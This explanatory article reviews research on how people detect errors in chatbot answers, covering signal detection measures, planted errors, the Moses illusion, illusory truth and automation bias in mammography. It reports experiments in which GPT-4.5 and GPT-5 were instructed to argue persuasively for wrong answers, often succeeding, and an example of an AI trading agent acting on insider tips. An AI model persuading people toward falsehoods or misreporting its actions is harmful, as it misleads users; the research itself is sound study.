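# Who catches AI errors: domain knowledge, AI literacy and users' judgement of their own skill

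## What it means to catch an AI error, and how catching is measured

Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Researchers call a wrong answer a hallucination when the model has made up something plausible. Developers have made hallucinations less common but have not eliminated them, and the reader is often the only check. Researchers study who notices AI errors, how often, and what those people know that others do not. This work grew out of older research on how people supervise automatic equipment. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin trace that research back nearly fifty years in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*.

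Suppose a woman with pancreatic cancer has lost a lot of weight and asks a chatbot what she should eat. The chatbot tells her to keep to low-fat food, because the pancreas makes the enzymes that digest fat and a damaged pancreas needs rest. This is wrong. According to Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?*, a patient page updated in May 2026, there is no food that people should avoid because of the disease. Patients who have lost weight should stay away from low-fat products and take more of their enzyme replacement with fatty meals.

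Three people read the reply. A dietitian who works with cancer patients rejects it almost at once because she gives the opposite advice every week. A software developer who uses chatbots all day knows nothing about the pancreas, but he knows that chatbots confidently make false statements and that he could check a second source in a minute. Whether he catches the error depends on whether he checks. A retired history teacher who has hardly used a chatbot reads the reply carefully, looking for a gap in the argument, and finds none. The premise about enzymes is true and the conclusion seems to follow, so her care may even make the advice more convincing to her.

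The dietitian has domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of the answer's subject, which in other cases could be radiology, contract law or Python. The developer may have AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, and skill in using and evaluating them. His long hours with chatbots do not guarantee it, because he learns nothing from errors he does not notice. Researchers measure AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves or by testing them, and these are different measures. The teacher has general education and practice in reasoning. Metacognition, a person's monitoring of their own knowledge and performance, also matters, because the developer may wrongly believe he is good at spotting errors.

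Catching an error takes more than doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments, separates skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without having found anything wrong with it. The review also describes two routes to skepticism. Readers may doubt an answer because it is implausible or conflicts with what they already know, as the dietitian does. They may also doubt it because they know that this type of content, such as figures, citations or medical guidance, is more error-prone or carries higher stakes, as the developer does. The difference matters for measurement because, until he looks something up, the developer has as much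 reason to doubt a correct piece of dietary advice as a false one.

### Detection, false alarms and sensitivity

An AI answer is right or wrong, and the reader accepts it or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Reader flags or rejects it | Reader accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer is wrong | Hit | Miss (overreliance) |
| AI answer is right | False alarm (underreliance) | Correct acceptance |

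The error detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of wrong AI answers that a person rejects or flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct AI answers that the person rejects or flags. Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one.

Overreliance describes an outcome, whatever its cause. The history teacher accepted the dietary advice because she did not know enough to question it. Automation bias is the narrower tendency to follow an automated recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. A dietitian who found the advice odd but deferred to the chatbot anyway would be showing automation bias. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who study how people review AI-written plans, cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people followed wrong suggestions although they would have chosen better alone. People can also rely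 on a tool too little, abandoning it after seeing it make minor mistakes, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

The hit rate means little by itself, since a person who rejects everything catches every error. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, puts the two rates together. In this theory doubt is a quantity. Each answer raises some amount of it in the reader, wrong answers raise more on average than right ones, and the amounts scatter around the two averages in bell curves of equal width. The reader flags an answer when the doubt passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe the reader:

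d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the centre: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves and measures how well a person tells wrong answers from right ones, regardless of how suspicious they are in general. A d′ of zero means they cannot tell the two apart. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the person tends to accept answers, and a negative c means they tend to flag them. Learning about pancreatic cancer should raise d′ on questions about pancreatic cancer, whereas general distrust of chatbots changes only c.

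Researchers define a hit differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on social media images with 1,354 participants, a hit is rating a true claim as true. Counting a detected error as the hit instead leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c can mean credulity in one paper and suspicion in another.

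### One hundred answers, three readers

Take 100 answers from an AI system that gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and three people who each judge all of them.

| | Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | Right answers flagged (of 80) | d′ | c | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 14 | 24 | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
| Reader B | 10 | 8 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 82% |
| Reader C | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | 80% |

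Reader C accepts every answer and catches no errors, yet scores ten points higher than Reader A, who catches the most. Overall accuracy doesn't show how well a reader detects errors, because most of the answers are right and readers get credit for accepting them.

Accuracy also doesn't show why A and B differ. B catches four fewer errors than A but has higher sensitivity. With the same d′ and a threshold at the midpoint, B would flag about 15 wrong answers and 21 right ones, doing better than A on both counts. Higher stakes might overcome B's reluctance to flag answers, but A would have to learn something to improve. As they stand, A's four extra catches come with sixteen extra false alarms, so A is the better reviewer only where a missed error is worse than four needless rejections.

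Reader C has no d′ because z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers usually avoid this problem with a small correction. For example, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. For Reader C, that gives a hit rate of 0.5/21, a false alarm rate of 0.5/81 and a d′ of about 0.5. This looks like modest skill, but it is an artefact of having fewer wrong answers than right ones. Average d′ therefore deserves some caution in studies that include many people who accept everything.

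There is a second way to separate detection from accuracy, and it suits tasks in which people give an answer of their own instead of flagging the AI's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write q1 for human accuracy on the items that the AI gets right and q0 for human accuracy on the items that it gets wrong. If a is the AI's own accuracy, then

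overall accuracy = a·q1 + (1 − a)·q0

Reader B's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82. For Reader C, q1 is 1 and q0 is 0. Because a is usually well above one half, a small gain in q1 can offset a large loss in q0. If a new explanation feature raised B's q1 from 0.90 to 0.98 but cut q0 from 0.50 to 0.30, B's overall accuracy would rise to about 0.84, while B would correct 40% fewer errors. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern among 416 raters, who corrected the AI's errors less often with AI assistance, even where their overall accuracy rose.

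When the task is to flag or accept the AI's answer, q0 is the hit rate and q1 is one minus the false alarm rate. When people must supply the right answer themselves, q0 also depends on whether they can find it after rejecting the AI's. In a quiz with four options, a student who rightly distrusts the chatbot's choice must still pick the correct answer from the other three.

### What researchers vary, and what it does to the result

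Most experiments use planted errors, which are mistakes that researchers deliberately put into an AI answer. For *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write a correct answer, a subtly false answer and a grossly false answer to each of 54 general-knowledge questions. When the question was what colour the Sun is when seen from space, the subtly false answer was pale violet, and the grossly false answer was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies keep this secret. Pak and colleagues asked commercial chatbots to play a professor giving a wrong answer in the style of an encyclopedia. One resulting answer credited the design of Hearst Castle to an invented Italian immigrant instead of its real architect, Julia Morgan.

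When researchers plant errors, they know where each one is and how many there are, and they can show the same question with a right answer to one person and a wrong answer to another. But they also decide how hard the errors are to spot. On a five-point accuracy scale, Nahar's participants who saw no warning gave the correct answers 3.98 on average, the subtle errors 3.29 and the gross ones 2.56. The subtle errors were rated above the midpoint, so a study with only gross errors would make the public look much better at spotting errors. Professionals do not always do well on planted errors either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

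Natural errors are those that the system made itself. For example, Google's 2024 research paper on Med-Gemini, a medical model, included a finding in the "basilar ganglia", a part of the brain that does not exist. According to The Verge, nobody at Google caught the error in the paper or in the blog post announcing it until a neurologist, Bryan Moore, flagged it. Natural errors occur where the model is weak, and its readers may well be weak in the same areas. These errors are also harder to study, because someone has to establish independently which answers are wrong. Shi and colleagues studied natural errors using reference answers that had to be at least 90% accurate, so a few of the "errors" may be correct answers. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies in a table and describe the errors in only one as "naturalistic". In that study, members of the public used a chatbot on ten medical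 scenarios.

Results also depend on whether participants expect errors. Nahar and colleagues showed about half of their 419 participants a notice, modelled on ChatGPT's own, that the responses might contain inaccurate information. Ratings of the subtle errors fell from 3.29 to 3.13 and ratings of the gross ones from 2.56 to 2.30, while ratings of correct answers did not change. This suggests that the notice made participants slightly better at telling errors from correct answers, rather than more suspicious of every answer. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed results of the measures they reviewed; a line stating that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice.

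Asking people to judge an answer's accuracy can alert them to errors much as a warning does. Everyone in the study by Nahar and colleagues had to rate how accurate each answer was, whether or not they saw the notice, and people in ordinary cooperative conversation seldom assess truth unless something prompts them. Someone asking about a diet isn't asked to rate the answer, and she may not see a notice either. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, carried no disclaimer when they first presented medical advice, as Gregory reported in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. Experiments that tell participants to judge accuracy therefore probably overstate how much people notice unprompted. They may also understate the value of AI literacy, because the instructions give every participant knowledge that the software developer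 already had.

Whether a study lets people look things up affects which kind of knowledge helps them catch errors. If they can't, the study measures what they already know, which favours the dietitian. If they can, the developer can check a vague suspicion, and the result depends on whether he makes the effort, finds a good source and understands it. Making checking easier then matters a great deal. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources, while explanations without sources could make them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

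The last choice is whether people see the AI answer before or after they give their own. If they answer first, the researcher can see directly who gives up a correct answer for a wrong one, which is the clearest evidence of automation bias. Rates measured this way count only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at the start, so they leave out people who made the AI's mistake unaided. If the AI answer comes first, as in the quiz by Pak and colleagues, the researcher doesn't know what each participant would have said alone and has to compare them with a group that had no AI. *Beyond AI advice* describes the calculation as a ratio of actual to potential change. Suppose 60% of people answer a question correctly alone and 45% do so after seeing a wrong AI answer. The change is 15 points out of a possible 60, so an estimated quarter of the people who would have been right alone accepted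 the wrong advice.

Showing participants the AI's answer first is closer to how people use chatbots. Having them answer first is itself a mild intervention, since designers sometimes delay the AI's recommendation to reduce overreliance. Studies that use this order will therefore tend to find less overreliance than the same people would show in everyday use.

### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

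The share of wrong answers is itself something that experimenters set, and in everyday use it falls as models improve. Suppose a reader wants only to make as many correct judgements as possible. Signal detection theory gives the best threshold for such a person:

c = ln[a / (1 − a)] / d′

With Reader B's sensitivity of 1.28 and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the best c is about 1.08, and the reader catches about a third of the errors. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the best c rises to about 2.30 and the reader catches 5% of the errors, even though the reader's ability is the same. When errors are rare, most of a reader's doubts are about correct answers, so readers do better to ignore them. The number of errors that get through falls from about 13 per hundred answers to about 5, but nearly all of that improvement comes from the AI. The reader removes six or seven errors per hundred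 answers in the first case and about one per four hundred answers in the second.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment in which people labelled images, participants missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Pooling several people's judgements helped in almost every condition, but not where it would have been most useful. In one of the paper's studies, when only 10% of the images were targets, adding more judgements per image raised the miss rate, because when each person usually misses a target, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it. The experiment used images, so applying its results to paragraphs of text is an inference, though a reasonable one.

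People are also more willing to rely on a tool with a good record. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams with one, three or five failures, and then bid for the chance to use it on a task with a 50-cent reward. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so five times as many failures lowered the average bid by only six cents. Older work on automation describes a "lumberjack effect", in which more reliable systems do more damage when they fail because people have come to depend on them.

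Employers can pay human supervisors to stay alert, but Bastani and Cachon calculated that the pay needed rises as the AI gets more accurate. A higher volume of work adds to the difficulty. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI tools triple the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

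Experiments tend to use AI that is often wrong. Pak and colleagues made their chatbot answer 9 of 30 questions incorrectly, an error rate within the range of published estimates for chatbots at the time. Two thirds of the answers that Nahar's participants read were false. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which the AI models they used for screening scored below 70%. A high error rate gives researchers enough errors to count, but it probably also makes readers look more alert than they would be with a system that is nearly always right.

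## How knowledge exposes an error, and how it fails to

The dietitian who rejects the low-fat advice could have failed at three points. First, she has to notice the claim and treat it as something that could be false. On a bad day she might skim a long answer and miss the sentence about fat. Second, she has to recall what she knows that contradicts it, here that patients who have lost weight should avoid low-fat products. She might instead read the claim, agree that the pancreas makes the enzymes that digest fat, and carry on without thinking of her own patients. Third, she has to act on the contradiction by trusting her own knowledge over the chatbot's reply. She might see the conflict but suppose that the chatbot had found a newer guideline.

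All three failures end with someone accepting a wrong answer, but they need different remedies. More training in dietetics won't help a dietitian who skims, and a general warning does little for one who sees the error but thinks the chatbot knows better. Researchers try to separate attention, retrieval and action by holding some of them fixed. They test afterwards whether people knew the relevant fact, print the error in bold to make it hard to miss, or record people's own answers before showing them the AI's.

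### Attention: which errors experts look for

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists judge AI answers to questions about papers they had written and so knew well. The answers came from a system that looks up passages in research papers and has a language model write a reply from them, so the errors arose naturally. Three scientists with between 15 and 40 years of research experience worked through 68 question-answer pairs with a language-model developer and a specialist in human-computer interaction, and sorted the errors into 20 patterns in seven categories. The patterns include several kinds of hallucination, such as fabricated citations and invented technical terms, and failures to combine what several papers say.

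One question was about how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into use. The AI's answer named a place and a year and reported that 8 of 185 microphones needed replacing. The expert judged this accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main test, which had produced most of the lessons about the array. The expert also marked an error in the chronology. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail and crucial information, but didn't know what was missing.

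The researchers then watched and interviewed 10 more scientists from various fields of science and engineering as they judged answers about their own papers. Unprompted, these scientists found errors of correctness and completeness. With the list of error patterns in front of them, they also found problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle hallucinations and citation errors. One possible explanation is that memory guides attention. An author remembers her main findings, so she notices when an answer contradicts or omits them. She probably doesn't remember her reference list as well, so she can miss a false citation in the right format unless something prompts her to check it.

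The scientists also used their own strategies, checking whether the technical wording was precise, judging answers by the qualities they valued, and reflecting on how they judged. They cared most about different kinds of error, so two people with equal knowledge of a subject may catch different errors in the same answer.

Ten interviews can't establish how much the list helps. The scientists looked at the answers a second time when they used it, and they might have found some of the same errors on a second look without it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues write only that the list "appeared to help". Still, the participants had about as much domain knowledge as anyone could have, and they gained from a written piece of AI literacy, a catalogue of the ways language models go wrong.

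People also seem to pay less attention as the reading gets denser. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators score answers from several anonymised language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues, and wrong answers passed because they were well written. The evaluators also blurred criteria they were supposed to score separately, such as correctness and relevance. The researchers changed the scoring method between rounds, so they can't attribute these changes to density alone, and the evaluators may have got tired. Dense text or fatigue could also affect someone reading several long chatbot replies in a row.

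### Retrieval: knowing the fact and missing the error

People can read a false statement carefully, know the fact that refutes it, and still miss the error. The classic demonstration is the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson reported in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). They asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. About four in five answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. The researchers had warned them that some questions might have something wrong with them and had them read the questions aloud, so people weren't simply trusting the questioner completely or skipping the name.

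The illusion depends on how well the wrong name fits. Hardly anyone is fooled by a question about Nixon's ark, but Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who receive instructions from God and have a famous story involving water. Reder and Kusbit tested several explanations in 1991 and argued for partial matching, in which people compare a question only loosely with what they remember and answer if the match is close enough. This is usually sensible, because speakers often make small slips and a listener who checked every word against memory would struggle to keep up with a conversation.

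This is a bad habit when reading text from a language model, though, because the model's mistakes are often close to the truth. The "basilar ganglia" in Google's Med-Gemini paper may be an example. The correct term is basal ganglia, but the basilar artery is nearby, and the invented name looks right to anyone who half remembers both. We don't know whether the people who read the paper before publication missed the error for this reason, but they could have noticed it, and at least some of them presumably knew the correct term.

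*Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) tested whether expertise protects people from overlooking errors. Graduate students in biology and in history were given questions from both fields, some of which contained a false assumption, and were asked to watch for errors. One question was in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were actually searching for gold, in California. Each student was an expert on half the questions and a novice on the other half, so the two groups, which had similar amounts of education, served as controls for each other. Any advantage that biologists had on biology questions therefore had to come from knowing biology.

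Students fell for fewer false assumptions in their own field, and they were less likely to repeat the errors later as facts. But they still fell for some, even when the researchers printed the errors in bold and underlined them. A reader who notices the word "oil", knows about the Gold Rush and still answers "California" must have failed to compare the word with what she knows. Cantor and Marsh concluded that even experts often judge truth by shortcuts instead of retrieving the facts, and that people may not use even knowledge they have learned thoroughly.

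The students knew to look for errors, so a biologist who asks a chatbot to summarise some background reading will probably miss more of them. On the other hand, a quiz question mentions the false assumption in passing while asking about something else, whereas a chatbot often states its error outright. A plain assertion such as "the forty-niners were searching for oil" may be easier to reject.

People rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Researchers long assumed that this happened only when people didn't know the answer. Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh tested the assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015). Participants read some statements, rated the truth of those and new ones on a six-point scale, and later took a test of whether they knew the relevant facts. Repetition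 raised the ratings of false statements even when participants knew enough to refute them. One false statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear, which people who know the word "kilt" could be expected to reject.

The explanation is fluency, the ease with which a person processes a statement. Repetition makes a sentence easier to read, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. In a second experiment, Fazio and colleagues compared two mathematical models of how people combine fluency with knowledge. In one, people look for relevant knowledge first and rely on fluency only if they find none. In the other, people sometimes rely on fluency even when they have the knowledge, which the researchers call knowledge neglect. The second model described the judgements better.

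The study varied repetition, not writing style, so applying it to chatbots requires some inference. Chatbot replies are usually easy to read, and they often state the same claim in the opening line, the body and a summary. If ease of reading makes false statements seem truer to people who know better, chatbots' errors probably benefit from it. The effect may be too small to change what people believe, though. Fazio and colleagues measured ratings, and people can rate a known falsehood as somewhat truer than before without coming to believe it.

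*An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) reports a partial remedy. Some participants judged whether statements were true when they first read them. Repetition then no longer made those statements seem truer, but only where the participants had relevant knowledge. Asking whether a claim was true helped people use what they already knew. By the same logic, the software developer's habit of doubting chatbots would help him more if he were reading about Python than about the pancreas.

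### Action: giving up a correct answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied what happens when attention and retrieval have both worked, so that a reader has the right answer and can see that the AI's is different. In each of their four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, without being allowed to look anything up, and rated their confidence in every answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for whichever answer they assigned to it, so its errors were planted. Participants were told that the advisor might not always be correct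 and that they should think critically about what it said.

The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. A helpful advisor always argued for the correct answer, and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always argued against the participant's answer.

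The third experiment is the hardest test because its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. After exclusions, the sample was 420 undergraduates, whose confidence on that question averaged 95%. Some had a conversation with the AI, while others saw a single line in which the AI named the wrong option as correct, without giving reasons. Overall, 29% switched from their correct answer to the wrong one, including 42% of those who had a conversation and 17% of those who saw only the one-line hint. The researchers calculated that about 3% would have switched by chance, given how confident they were.

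| Share who switched to the wrong answer | After a helpful record | After an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

An advisor's track record influenced students only when they received feedback. Without it, they gave in about as often to an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row as to one that had been right four times (the difference between 48% and 38% could be due to chance). Each advisor had agreed with them in two conversations and disagreed in two, so agreement didn't help them tell a good advisor from a bad one. They could judge only by the quality of the advisors' arguments, and that was not enough to change whom they trusted.

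The 67% is the easiest figure in the table to defend, although it looks alarming. A student in that group had just seen the advisor correct two of her own confident mistakes, so when it disagreed with her a third time, she had good reason to think she was wrong again. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. The researchers had picked questions that most people find difficult, and average accuracy in the first two experiments was 49%, no better than tossing a coin. Unlike the researchers, the students had no answer key to tell them which of their answers were correct.

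"Knowledge" in this experiment covers everything from real understanding to a strong hunch that happened to be right. The dietitian's knowledge of pancreatic cancer is firmer, since she has applied it every week and seen the results. The experiments don't show how she would hold up against five minutes of argument, but people who were right were harder to persuade when they were more confident. In an analysis covering all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the AI would persuade 82% of people who were right and 50% confident, and 60% of people who were right and 90% confident. Confidence mattered less for people who were wrong. At 50% confidence, the AI was about as persuasive when it argued for a falsehood as when it argued for the truth. At 90%, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

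The first two experiments show that people are easily persuaded when they are unsure. The fifth question in each was one that the participant had answered with low confidence, whether correctly or not. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations persuaded 89% of participants. With feedback, it still persuaded 61%, even though participants in that group afterwards rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Those who followed it may have trusted their own weak hunches even less.

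However, argument can mislead people as well as help them spot errors. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, students who disagreed with the advisor came round to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. With the one-line hints there was no such gap. A person can check the reasons given in a conversation against what she knows, which she can't do with a bare verdict. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and reaches its full size on day 10, was half that size. The right answer is day 9, but GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, and it conceded in 54% of those conversations. An error that leads to an obvious contradiction is easy to expose by asking about it, which requires patience more than expertise.

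Students who had resisted some of the advisor's false claims in the early conversations still trusted it on the last question as much as the other students did. Jones and colleagues suggest that a person may feel sure enough to keep her own answer but not sure enough to decide that the advisor is unreliable. If that is right, people may learn little about a tool even from the errors they notice in everyday use, unless something outside the conversation confirms that they were errors. Most people who ask a chatbot about their diet or their pension get no such confirmation, or get it years later.

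The fourth experiment compared AI advisors with human ones. The researchers recruited adults online, used GPT-5, gave everyone feedback, and chose the fifth question from the answers that participants had been most confident about, right or wrong. Average confidence on it was 90%. GPT-5 persuaded 63% of the participants who were right to switch to the wrong answer, while human advisors persuaded 33%. Humans did worst when they had to argue for a falsehood after getting the question right themselves, succeeding only 26% of the time. Participants may have noticed something in the way a person defends a claim he doesn't believe. GPT-5 gave them far fewer cues. Its messages were about four times as long as the human ones, it used far more mathematics, and it did not concede once in 702 conversations.

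In the experiments, participants who rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability more highly were more confident and more accurate at the start, but no better at holding on to a correct answer under pressure. A liking for effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition, did predict resistance. Participants one standard deviation higher on it were persuaded about four percentage points less often. This is not a fair test of expertise, because the expertise ratings were self-reports, mostly from undergraduates, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". The result does suggest that a course or two in physics helps people reach the right answer but does not much help them keep it.

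Several features of the experiments probably make people look easier to mislead than they would be in practice. Nobody paid the participants for correct answers, and chatbots don't normally have instructions to keep defending a falsehood. Jones and colleagues also measured what people thought immediately after each conversation, so they don't know how many would have changed their minds back the next day.

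### When the AI's suggestion comes first

Participants in those experiments had committed to an answer before the AI disagreed, so they could easily see the contradiction. People who read the AI's answer first may never form a view for it to contradict. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from their 416 raters, who were people who do AI-related tasks online. The items came from eight datasets. Some asked whether a message from an AI was deceptive, others whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a plan, and others which statements about a culture were true. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

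Raters in one condition worked without help. In another, they saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. To avoid overreliance, the researchers put the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence in them. They hoped that seeing alternatives would help raters recognise when the model's top answer was wrong.

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions, because gains on the items Sonnet got right nearly offset losses on the items it got wrong. Working alone, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items. On those items, raters' accuracy (q1) rose by 7.3 points with the suggestions, from about 76.3% to about 83.6%. On the items Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy (q0) fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The 76.3% estimate follows from the 15.5% of all items on which Sonnet was right and unaided raters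 were wrong.

Without help: 0.653 × 0.763 + 0.347 × 0.367 ≈ 0.625

With suggestions: 0.653 × 0.836 + 0.347 × 0.206 ≈ 0.617

In whole numbers, this is what happens to 1,000 items:

| | Sonnet right (653 items) | Sonnet wrong (347 items) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Raters with suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

With the suggestions, raters made 48 more correct judgements where the AI was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong. If the raters' job is to catch the AI's errors, the gain matters little because the AI's answer was already correct in those cases, while the loss falls in the cases they are employed to catch.

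The researchers also used Google's Gemini to test a method that breaks a task into smaller questions and leaves the uncertain ones to the human. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the dataset about cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions in advance, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational rather than causal. They ran the conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026, and it isn't clear from their records that they assigned people to conditions at random. The raters who saw suggestions may therefore have differed from those who didn't. A difference in general ability is unlikely to explain the results, because a weaker group should do worse on every kind of item, and the assisted raters did better on the items that the AI got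 right. Also, "items Sonnet got wrong" refers to Sonnet's answers when it worked alone. The suggestions that raters saw could differ from those answers, partly because the assistant had no web search on two datasets where the standalone model did. The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% is therefore closely related to the rate at which people accept wrong advice, but doesn't measure it directly.

Part of the explanation for the fall is that raters seldom picked the right candidate when the model's favourite was wrong but another on the list was right. Among those who chose from the list, 11% did so on the items about deceptive messages and 16% on a set that asked which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Individual cases also help to explain the fall. In one, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted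 directly on them. The reference answer is that the message was not deceptive, because it disclosed the tips. All three unaided raters got this right. Three others saw the correct alternative alongside a suggestion that the message tried to obscure the real reason for the trade, and all three called the message deceptive. Their confidence was 50%, 25% and 50%, lower than that of the unaided raters.

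Shi and colleagues write that these three "doubted and deferred anyway". This is another failure of action if the raters doubted the suggestion because they had read the message correctly, then set that reading aside. But the suggestion may instead have led them to look for what the AI had described, so that they never reached the reading that the unaided raters found. Nobody recorded what the assisted raters thought before they saw the list, so we can't tell which happened. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict and had to draw their own conclusions.

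## Experience and wrong AI advice in medical imaging

When a rater in the study by Shi and colleagues followed a wrong suggestion, nobody could tell how much he knew about the task or what he would have answered alone. Medical imaging allows a cleaner test. Most scans have a right answer, which researchers can establish from biopsies, later examinations or the agreement of several specialists. The people who interpret them range from first-year trainees to specialists with decades of practice. An imaging AI often gives its advice as a single grade or a mark on the image, so researchers can replace a right suggestion with a wrong one without changing anything else.

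### Twenty-seven radiologists and fifty mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a grade for each image, but the researchers controlled the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

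Eleven of the radiologists were inexperienced and had been reading mammograms for five months on average, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Another eleven were moderately experienced, and the five very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years of practice on average.

| Share of mammograms graded correctly | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
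| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The left column shows the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct. They had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment has no figures for unaided reading, and the gap between the columns combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. The Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal in which the study appeared, wrote in its press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), that experienced radiologists "saw their accuracy fall" from 82% to 45.5%, which encourages readers to mistake the left column for unaided accuracy. The inexperienced group's 79.7% probably depended heavily on the suggestions, since people with five months' practice would be unlikely to match 15-year veterans on their own.

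The missing figures also make it hard to say what experience contributed, because the published accuracy figures fit two different scenarios. Suppose that, without AI, the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 33% of the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms correctly and the very experienced ones 76%. Each group would then have lost about 40% of its correct grades to wrong advice, so the very experienced radiologists would have known more but been just as ready to give up a right answer. If both groups would instead have graded 60% correctly, the inexperienced radiologists lost two thirds of their correct grades and the very experienced ones about a quarter.

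Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly the radiologists' grades leaned towards the AI's wrong suggestions. When the AI suggested too high a grade, the average bias score was 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. These scores are better evidence that experience reduces deference, although they may include some mistakes that people would have made without the AI. The very experienced group still got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong.

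### Reading the same scans with and without AI

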